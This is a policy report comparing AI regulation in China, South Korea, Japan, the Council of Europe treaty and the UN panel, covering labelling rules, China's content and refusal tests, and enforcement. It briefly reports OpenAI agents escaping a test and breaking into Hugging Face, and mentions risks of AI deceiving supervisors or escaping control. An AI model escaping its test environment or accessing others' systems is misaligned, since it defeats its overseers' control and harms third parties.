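Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content as AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only technical traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

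A mandatory national standard, GB 45438, specifies what the labels look like. The text of a label on an image must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. On an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the text must be at least 54 pixels high, which an inspector can measure. The EU's marking duty sets no such measurements. But anyone can crop out the visible label, and a screenshot usually loses the hidden one. The platform then has to rely on its own detection software, which can miss AI-generated images or flag real ones.

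### No single AI statute

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives companies no specific new duty. The amendment matters more for its penalties. It raised the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

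An earlier plan for a general AI law has stalled. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes that a comprehensive law is not imminent and predicts that lawmakers will keep adding AI provisions to existing laws.

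This approach lets the CAC and a few ministries issue or revise a set of measures far more quickly than the legislature can pass a statute, and they can wait to see how a technology develops. But companies have to piece together their duties from several documents, which leave some matters uncovered.

Courts have begun to settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. In an opinion from autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider is liable only if it was at fault, so proving harm is not enough. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The court's standard is stricter for robots.

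### Thirty-one risks

In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published TC260-003, a technical document that supplied the test needed for the security assessment in the Interim Measures. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document gave companies a clear standard for the assessment. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) notes that it also added a check on the supply chain for a model's hardware and software.

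A full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates all of it. The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
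| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

### Tests on the training data

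The first tests take place before a company trains its model. The company samples each proposed source, such as a website or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls under one of the first 29 risks, the company must not collect from that source. After collecting data, the company must sample it again and apply the same limit.

The company then filters all the data it has kept. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

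The standard is stricter about personal information. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the training data, and if any of them contains personal information, the company must have the person's consent or another legal basis for using it. A single email address could fail the whole sample, so a company that relies on text from the open web, which is full of names and addresses, would struggle to pass. CSET doubts that the state can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how intensely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

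### Failing by one answer

To test the finished model, a company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on values and discrimination.

People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 random questions from this bank, and software also checks at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

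A model could do well on this test by refusing to answer sensitive questions, so the standard also tests refusals. The company writes 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, then draws a sample of at least 300 from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

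Here is an invented set of results for one chatbot:

| Test | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 913 of 1,000 (91.3%) | At least 900 | Pass |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) | At least 900 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 284 of 300 (94.7%) | At least 285 | Fail |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 12 of 300 (4%) | At most 15 | Pass |

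The chatbot fails overall, because the assessment requires a pass on every part. One more refusal would have been enough.

The standard applies its pass marks to the measured figure and makes no allowance for chance, a choice that Europe's committee also faces on accuracy. But a sample of 300 is small for this purpose. A model that refuses 95% of such questions in the long run would fail about four times in ten by chance, while one that refuses only 93% would pass about one time in ten. The assessment method also does not stop a company from drawing new questions and trying again.

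### What the pass mark leaves out

The 90% mark applies to the average across all the risks, and no single risk has its own minimum. A bank of 2,000 questions might include 20 about endangering someone's health, of which about ten would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in all ten cases would lose only one percentage point.

The company also writes its own questions for this assessment. The standard sets how many questions each risk needs, but not how hard they must be. A company could raise its score with easy questions, much as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice could set its risk tiers too high. Officials who test the model themselves before accepting a filing can catch this if their questions are harder.

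More importantly, the tests measure a model's answers to questions, not whether it can break into a computer network, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or deceive the people supervising it. Instructions for such a weapon would probably count as prohibited content, so the standard might catch a model that printed them. But it does not test how much the model could help a determined attacker over several weeks. It also would not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were carrying out a task rather than answering questions.

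The standard also requires companies to check a model regularly for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve customers. None of these safety measures has a pass mark like the one for content.

The standard's transparency rules are modest but easy to check. Providers must disclose a chatbot's intended uses and limitations and give a summary of the models and algorithms behind it. They must also let users opt out of having their messages used for training, for example through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. The standard does not require providers to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

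### A recommended standard with official force

The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard, which is what the "T" indicates. The labelling standard has the prefix GB and is mandatory. The marks within GB/T 45654 also differ in status. The 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text, while the refusal rates and the 96% mark for training data are in an appendix "for reference".

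But a company that wants to launch a public chatbot can hardly ignore the standard. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. A service with public influence needs a filing, so a recommended test becomes part of a compulsory procedure. The company whose chatbot missed one refusal might still persuade officials to accept it, because that mark is only for reference, but the company would have no right to insist.

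Unlike a European harmonised standard, GB/T 45654 gives companies no presumption of conformity, so a Chinese company could pass every test and still have to meet further demands from officials.

The organisations that drafted the tests include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement may have kept the tests practical, but it also means that some of the largest developers helped write tests they have to pass.

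### Removals, penalties and named apps

The clearest evidence of enforcement concerns content. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that by early September 2026 a national campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps.

The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to children. Published cases included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures. The CAC reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened checks on their chatbots' training data and output and put more work into labelling.

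Officials have also penalised labelling failures. The sanctioned apps include the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). On 15 September the CAC published another set of cases. Some involved AI labelling and security assessments, and one involved an intermediary that sold access to large models (HexCode, 2026, *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*).

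The campaign figures show that the CAC enforces its content rules on a very large scale and against well-known companies. However, the figures come from the regulator, and the removals they count may include trivial items. They do not include how many models failed the 90% test or how many filings officials rejected.

### Safety, censorship and discretion

The government presents content control as part of safety. According to the standard's introduction, generative AI has created many new risks, which makes a safety baseline urgent. The CAC describes its campaign as a way to curb misuse while helping AI applications develop in a healthy and orderly way. Some of this control is uncontroversial, since most governments want to stop people from using AI to clone a politician's voice or make sexual images of children.

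The objection is that the same test also protects the government from criticism. TC260 also wrote a companion standard on training data. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, "safety" in the draft of that standard includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. GB/T 45654 similarly treats harm to the "national image" as a risk alongside terrorism, so a truthful answer about a famine or a massacre could count against the model.

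Whether a model reaches each numerical pass mark depends on the assessor's judgement of what is acceptable. If one assessor objects to 80 of 1,000 answers, the model passes with 92%, but if a stricter assessor objects to 120 of the same answers, it fails with 88%. The company must write its own rules for telling the risks apart, but it cannot be sure that officials will apply them in the same way.

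Under the refusal test, a model must answer most questions about Chinese history, refuse those that are obviously extreme or designed to draw out prohibited content, and avoid harming the national image in its answers. The standard does not list the sensitive topics. A cautious company will probably train its model to repeat the official account, because that satisfies all three demands. Users might then never notice what a fluent answer leaves out, whereas a refusal would at least show them that the subject is sensitive.

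The Chinese standard gives companies clearer numerical targets than the European and Californian rules do, but many of the risks it tests for are political. Another country could use the same fixed samples, refusal tests and pass marks with a different list of risks.

### Severe risks, so far without binding tests

Chinese officials do discuss the risks that GB/T 45654 leaves out, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

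Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and misuse of open-source models, and that the Party's focus on information content had not weakened.

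TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface notes that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can predict or control. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The framework still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

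The three versions are guidance from a standards committee, TC260, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. They still suggest what rules may come next, because TC260 also wrote the content tests that regulators now use for filings. A warning about self-improving AI could become a requirement in the same way if the committee turned it into a test and the CAC made that test part of a compulsory procedure.

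The government has taken a small step in that direction for agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies published policy opinions on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the document as the first to treat agents as a separate subject, after years of regulation focused on filing, content and data. Under the opinions, users should keep the right to know what an agent does and to make the final decision. The CAC's explanation of the opinions warned of "loss of behavioral control", according to the news site Forkast.

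Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the document as high-level opinions that prepare for later rules, which is more accurate than Forkast's description of it as a regulation. A right to make the final decision would be hard to enforce without more detail. An agent might take 400 small steps to book a trip, and approving each one could be as much work for the user as booking it herself. To make the right workable, regulators would have to specify which steps need approval, such as paying money or deleting files.

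The government says publicly that it can manage these dangers without slowing AI down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see the technology as powerful but governable. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI "must be kept under human control". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that his foreign ministry that month dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development of the most advanced AI. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. At home, a company must show how its chatbot answers 1,000 questions before offering it to the public, but no comparable test checks whether people could stop an AI agent that had escaped their control.

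## South Korea and Japan: a statute with fines and a statute without

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law in January 2025, and Japan's AI Promotion Act followed in June. Both laws mainly promote AI and add some safeguards. South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaking certain rules. Japan's law has no penalties, so its government has to rely on advice and publicity.

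### What South Korea's law sets up

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated aims are to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The law provides for a national plan, a presidential committee to steer it, a policy centre and an AI safety institute. The current plan runs from 2026 to 2028. The US government's International Trade Administration also lists support for training data, data centres, start-ups and education for AI specialists. Since 21 July 2026, amendments have directed public bodies to consider AI products first, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

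In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor in Seoul who sits on the presidential committee, traces this mix to a political bargain. He writes that officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT mostly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, but accepted duties for companies because civic groups and progressive lawmakers would not have backed the bill without them.

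### Notices and labels

A company must tell users in advance if its product runs on generative AI, or on AI that the law classes as "high-impact". It can do this on the packaging, in the terms of use or on the screen.

The company must also label what generative AI produces. If people view the output only inside the app, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. Once they can download or share it, the company must add a mark to the content itself, which can be visible or readable only by software. If the mark is hidden, the company must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Realistic fakes must carry a mark that people can clearly recognise.

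The law firm Shin & Kim notes exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or where a company uses it only for internal business.

These duties are fairly easy to check, but people can crop out a visible mark, as they can in China. Park points out that the Act does not bind ordinary users, who make most deepfakes. A man who generates a fake video of his neighbour and crops out the label does not break this law, though he may break others.

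### Duties for high-impact systems

A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is for use in a listed area, such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending or school assessment. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their product qualifies, but they can ask the ministry to confirm. A company that offers such a system must have:

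- a plan for managing risks
- a plan for explaining the system's results
- a plan for protecting users
- people who oversee the system
- records showing that it took these steps

The explanation plan must cover the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The developer of an opaque model could argue that no current method reliably identifies the criteria behind its results. The Act does not specify how accurate an explanation must be, and the minister can only recommend that companies follow the ministry's detailed instructions.

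Companies must also "endeavor" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before offering it. There is no penalty for skipping the assessment, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

The ministry's guidelines, published on the day the Act took effect, narrowed the high-impact category considerably. They exclude most uses in which a person makes the final decision, so a hiring tool counts only if it is fully automated. The ministry said that few systems apart from highly automated cars currently qualify. But the Act's implementing decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties for high-impact systems if they comply with the law for their own sector.

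### The largest models

Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold as California's. The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor it for accidents. It sends the results to the ministry, whereas California makes companies publish theirs.

The decree adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to affect life, safety or basic rights broadly and seriously. The Korean ministry would probably have to show that a system meets all three conditions, whereas in the EU it is up to the company to argue that a model above the EU's threshold is safe enough.

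When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and only a few American models were estimated to have exceeded it. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative if they exceed any one of several limits, including total yearly revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of a million users in South Korea. This gives the ministry a contact in the country.

### Small fines, and a year without them

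According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a company can be fined only for giving no advance notice, failing to appoint a required representative, or ignoring an order to correct a violation. For any other violation, the ministry has to issue an order first, so a company that never wrote an explanation plan could wait for the order, write the plan then, and owe no fine.

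The maximum fine of 30 million won is also tiny for a large company. A company with revenue of 1 trillion won would pay at most 0.003% of that revenue, whereas the EU's 3% maximum would be 30 billion won.

Shin & Kim explain that the minister can investigate whether companies label their output and carry out their safety duties. But the ministry suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human-rights abuses. The duties still took effect, whereas Europe postponed its high-risk duties.

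The grace period ends in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The federation argued that the transparency criteria were unclear and that the detailed rules for high-impact AI were still not final. A developer quoted in its report worried about having to rebuild a system designed for provisional rules when those rules changed. Start-ups may be even less prepared. In a survey presented in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a compliance plan and were preparing.

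### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's law covers anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI in business, from a company training a frontier model to a bakery that takes orders through a chatbot. Article 7 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) encourages all of them to use AI actively and requires them to cooperate with national and local government measures, but the Act does not define cooperation.

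Japan's prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. It drafts a Basic Plan, which sets out the government's policy for promoting AI and the measures it should take. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The plan directs ministries, so a company cannot violate it, but a company's duty to cooperate could apply to measures that result from it.

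For safeguards, the Act requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms, some of which Japan helped shape through the G7's Hiroshima process. The government issued the guidelines four days before the cabinet approved the plan.

Article 16 of the Act also requires the government to analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give businesses guidance and advice based on what it learns. The headquarters can ask private companies for help, but the Act does not let officials search an office or fine a company for withholding documents, so an investigation depends largely on the company's willingness to cooperate.

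Officials' power to name a company is less clear. Chambers interprets Article 16 as letting the government publish a violator's name when necessary, and the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. But the article itself refers only to providing information and taking "other necessary measures", so a company could argue that it does not authorize naming.

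The Act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and social change. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, calls for a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

### A rejected applicant in each country

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool from a reseller. The tool scores a woman's application and automatically rejects it, and she receives an email that gives no reasons.

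| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI law cover the employer? | Not under the ministry's guidelines | Yes, as a business that uses AI |
| Must anyone tell her that AI was involved? | No. The seller must tell the employer. | No |
| Does the AI law let her demand reasons? | No | No |
| What can officials do? | Investigate the developer and the reseller, and order them to correct violations | Study the case, advise the employer and perhaps publish its name |
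| What if a company ignores them? | A fine of up to 30 million won | No penalty |

The South Korean result is strange because the Act lists hiring as a high-impact use. Park, who uses a similar example, explains that most of the Act's duties protect "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. The guidelines treat the employer as the user, so the developer and the reseller owe notice and protection to the employer, which already knows it bought an AI tool. The guidelines also recommend considering people like the applicant, but Park sees no clear basis for this in the Act.

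The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the Act's term for a business that uses AI more naturally covers the employer. The applicant might still lose, because she received a rejection rather than an AI service. The presidential committee has told the ministry to fix this by amending the Act to protect the "affected person" instead of the "user".

For now she has a better chance under South Korea's privacy law, which lets people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that existing laws still apply to AI. But if a recruiter had looked at her score and clicked "reject", the decision might no longer count as fully automated under either law. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that when a person makes the final decision, it was unclear how much an AI score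 must influence it before the high-impact rules apply.

The gap could be wider if the employer had built the tool itself. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang described a lender that develops its own AI to assess loans. The lender could argue that it provides its customers with loans rather than AI, so the Act does not apply. An employer could make the same argument, and there would be no outside developer or reseller to hold responsible. Kang urged the government to rule out this interpretation, but did not say that such companies are exempt.

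Business groups make the opposite complaint. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act, objecting that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers. Companies and lawyers apparently disagree about whether the law covers internal tools at all.

During the grace period, the Korean ministry would be unlikely to investigate a single rejection, but it might investigate evidence that the tool was systematically rejecting women, since that could amount to a human-rights abuse. Even then, an order to the developer would not get the applicant her interview or compensation. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress for victims.

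In Japan, officials could directly advise the employer to disclose its use of AI and give reasons, but they could not order it to do so. The applicant could report her case to them, though they might not pursue it. She could also rely on Japan's equal-opportunity law, which bans sex discrimination in recruitment, but she would struggle to prove discrimination without knowing why the tool rejected her.

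### Questions and amendments in South Korea's first year

By late September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were still confused about both eight months after the guidelines came out. The law professor Seon Ji-won suggested defining a "significant impact" in binding law rather than in a ministry notice.

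Lawmakers have not agreed on a direction for the Act. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns jobs and tasks to workers. Another would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. A third would have developers add machine-readable marks and companies that offer services to the public add visible ones. A fourth would let the state designate models that threaten national security and manage their risks.

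The government prefers modest changes to existing law. On 6 November the presidential committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A study group that the ministry ran for about eight months reached a similar position. Its draft, reported on 9 December, would tidy up the Act's terminology and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum (박, 2026, *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*).

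### Are light sanctions enough?

Supporters of light sanctions hope they will attract investment. Japan's government says it wants to be the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. Amazon Web Services has praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year, and argues that differing national rules discourage investment (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). The company sells AI services, so it has an interest in lenient rules. Its argument about differing rules also supports common standards, which could carry large or small fines.

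Flexibility is a better argument, because officials can correct bad advice quickly, while a later amendment does little to help a company that has already paid a large fine under a badly drafted rule. South Korea's law was clearly unfinished. Before it passed, the chairman of a parliamentary committee said lawmakers should approve it first and amend any incomplete parts later. Large fines for misunderstanding such a law would have been hard to justify.

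Existing laws can also regulate some uses of AI. A regulator of medical devices knows more about a diagnostic tool than a telecoms ministry does, and two sets of rules for the same tool may add cost without making patients safer. Park favours this approach and would eventually move South Korea towards rules for each sector. But it protects people only where a sector's law covers the problem, and the rejected applicant in Japan still has no law that clearly entitles her to reasons.

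One argument against small fines is that a company can save money by paying them instead of complying. If a proper explanation system cost 200 million won, a company that ignored an order to build one and paid the maximum fine of 30 million would save 170 million, unless the ministry fined it again. Advice and publicity may not work much better on a company that sells hiring software to other businesses, because most applicants have never heard of the company, so it has less to lose from being named than a consumer brand does.

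In January, civic groups in South Korea accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and rights. The country's human rights commission had already objected to postponing enforcement. Employers want a longer grace period because the rules are unclear. That is a fair reason to postpone fines over high-impact AI, but a weaker reason to postpone fines for not disclosing that a chatbot uses AI, since most companies could comply with one line on the screen.

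Neither side has much evidence yet. The 461 queries suggest that some companies take the duties seriously even without fines. The survey of start-ups suggests otherwise, but it dates from around the time the Act took effect, when companies had barely seen the final guidelines. Neither measures how many companies comply. The ministry could find out fairly cheaply by checking a few hundred chatbots and image generators for the required notices and labels before the fines begin, then checking them again a year later. Japan could run similar checks before and after it advises an industry.

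## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations panel

The first binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Like Japan's AI law, it contains duties but no fines, and it applies to companies only through national law. The United Nations (UN) has instead set up a panel of scientists that reports on AI and a forum where governments discuss it.

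### What the treaty requires of governments

The Convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design until people stop using them. These are the duties that matter most for transparency and safety:

- **Transparency and oversight (Article 8).** Governments must ensure "adequate" requirements that suit the context and the risks, including on identifying AI-generated content.
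- **Accountability (Article 9).** They must ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **Remedies (Article 14).** People whose rights an AI system has violated must have accessible and effective remedies.
- **Notice (Article 15).** Governments must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine.
- **Risk management (Article 16).** Governments must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. They must also assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

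The articles do not mention explainability, but the details of Article 14 come close to a right to an explanation.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it has to carry out the treaty's duties only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are among the Council's 46 member states, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

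Only the EU has ratified the Convention. It did so on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No EU member state has signed separately, but under EU law, agreements the EU concludes also bind its members.

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. If all four did so on 10 December 2026, a three-month waiting period would end on 10 March 2027 and the Convention would take effect on 1 April.

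That seems unlikely. In September 2026, eighteen months after Switzerland signed the treaty, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a conference in Zurich to discuss the country's path to ratification. In the United States, ratifying a treaty normally requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

### Choices the text leaves open

The Convention fully applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must either apply the Convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

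The three declarations in the Dutch database differ considerably. Norway will apply the principles and duties to companies. The EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. All three have met the duty to make a declaration, but a Ukrainian company cannot tell from its government's declaration what it will have to do.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's approach to public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The countries drafting it included the United States, Canada and Japan, which regulate companies very differently from the EU. Giving states a choice of methods made it easier for all of them to sign.

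Governments can also choose not to apply the Convention to activities that protect their "national security interests", a phrase the treaty does not define. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. If a police force used face recognition at a demonstration and the interior ministry described this as counter-terrorism, the government could argue that the Convention's duties on notice, records and complaints did not apply. The treaty has no procedure for approving such a claim in advance. The police would still have to respect international human rights law.

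The Convention has a narrower research exemption than the AI Act. It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception fits the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. A government could argue that a test that could reach another company's systems threatened the privacy of people whose data was stored there. But the Convention would only require the government to address that risk, and would not impose any duty on OpenAI.

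Article 1 gives governments the most discretion. It requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", so a government could pass a statute, issue instructions to its ministries or conclude that its existing law is enough. The word "appropriate" is also a problem in the AI Act, but a standards committee is turning it into tests there, and the Convention provides for no such committee. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the treaty, but the report is expressly not an authoritative interpretation.

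### From Article 14 to a welfare office

Suppose a welfare office in a country that has ratified the Convention uses software to look for fraud. The software flags a man's file, and a caseworker signs a letter stopping his housing benefit. The letter mentions only "irregularities".

Article 14 covers decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system, so the caseworker's signature doesn't necessarily take the case outside it. That is broader than the EU's GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions mainly cover those that no person really made. To carry out the article, the government has to settle several questions:

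| Wording of Article 14 | What the government must decide |
|---|---|
| Systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights" | Whether fraud-detection software for housing benefit is one of them |
| Relevant information "is documented" | Which records the office keeps, and for how long |
| People receive it "where appropriate and applicable" | Whether the man gets it with the letter, on request or not at all |
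| It is "sufficient" for contesting the decision | Whether the office must name the data that led to the flag |
| "An effective possibility" to complain | Who hears the complaint, and whether they can restore the benefit |

One government might amend its welfare law to require every such letter to name the main data behind the flag, and to give a tribunal 30 days to decide an appeal. The office would have to buy software that records those data, train caseworkers to check them and perhaps renegotiate its contract with the supplier. The man could then see, for instance, that the software had counted his brother's income as his own, and show that this was wrong.

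Another government might change nothing and report that it already "maintains" a suitable measure, citing an old law that lets citizens appeal against official decisions and ask for the reasons. That might be true if officials had to explain what the software did. But if they could give only "irregularities" as the reason, the man could appeal but wouldn't know what to dispute.

The second government could also argue that Article 14 requires remedies only as far as a country's other international obligations require them and its legal system allows. The treaty therefore adds least where existing protection is weakest. Still, the information people receive must be "sufficient for the affected persons to contest" a decision, and a one-word reason probably would not be.

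If a private landlord had used similar software to reject the man as a tenant, the result would depend on his government's declaration about companies. If the government had chosen as Norway did, the same principles would apply to the landlord. A government that chose "other measures" might rely on a voluntary code for landlords, and would have to defend that code as appropriate.

### Supervision without fines

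The Convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the EU and the states that have joined meet. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make specific recommendations on how to apply the treaty, but cannot fine anyone or order a government to change its law. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

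The man in the example could not take his case to the conference. If he lived in a member state of the Council of Europe, he might eventually reach the European Court of Human Rights, but only by showing a breach of the much older European Convention on Human Rights.

National supervision is potentially stronger. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. A country could give this body the power to inspect the welfare office's software and punish violations, or it could give the job to an existing human-rights commission with three AI specialists and no power to enter a building. The other parties could then use figures to question whether the commission's resources were adequate.

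The only reservation the Convention allows is for federal states, which may limit their commitments in areas that belong to their regions. A government therefore cannot ratify the treaty while opting out of its provisions on remedies, but it can leave the whole treaty after a little more than three months' notice.

### Forty scientists and a first report

The UN's plan began with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that its member states adopted in 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which, according to the United Nations, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

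The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. They do not represent their governments or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's job is to assess evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

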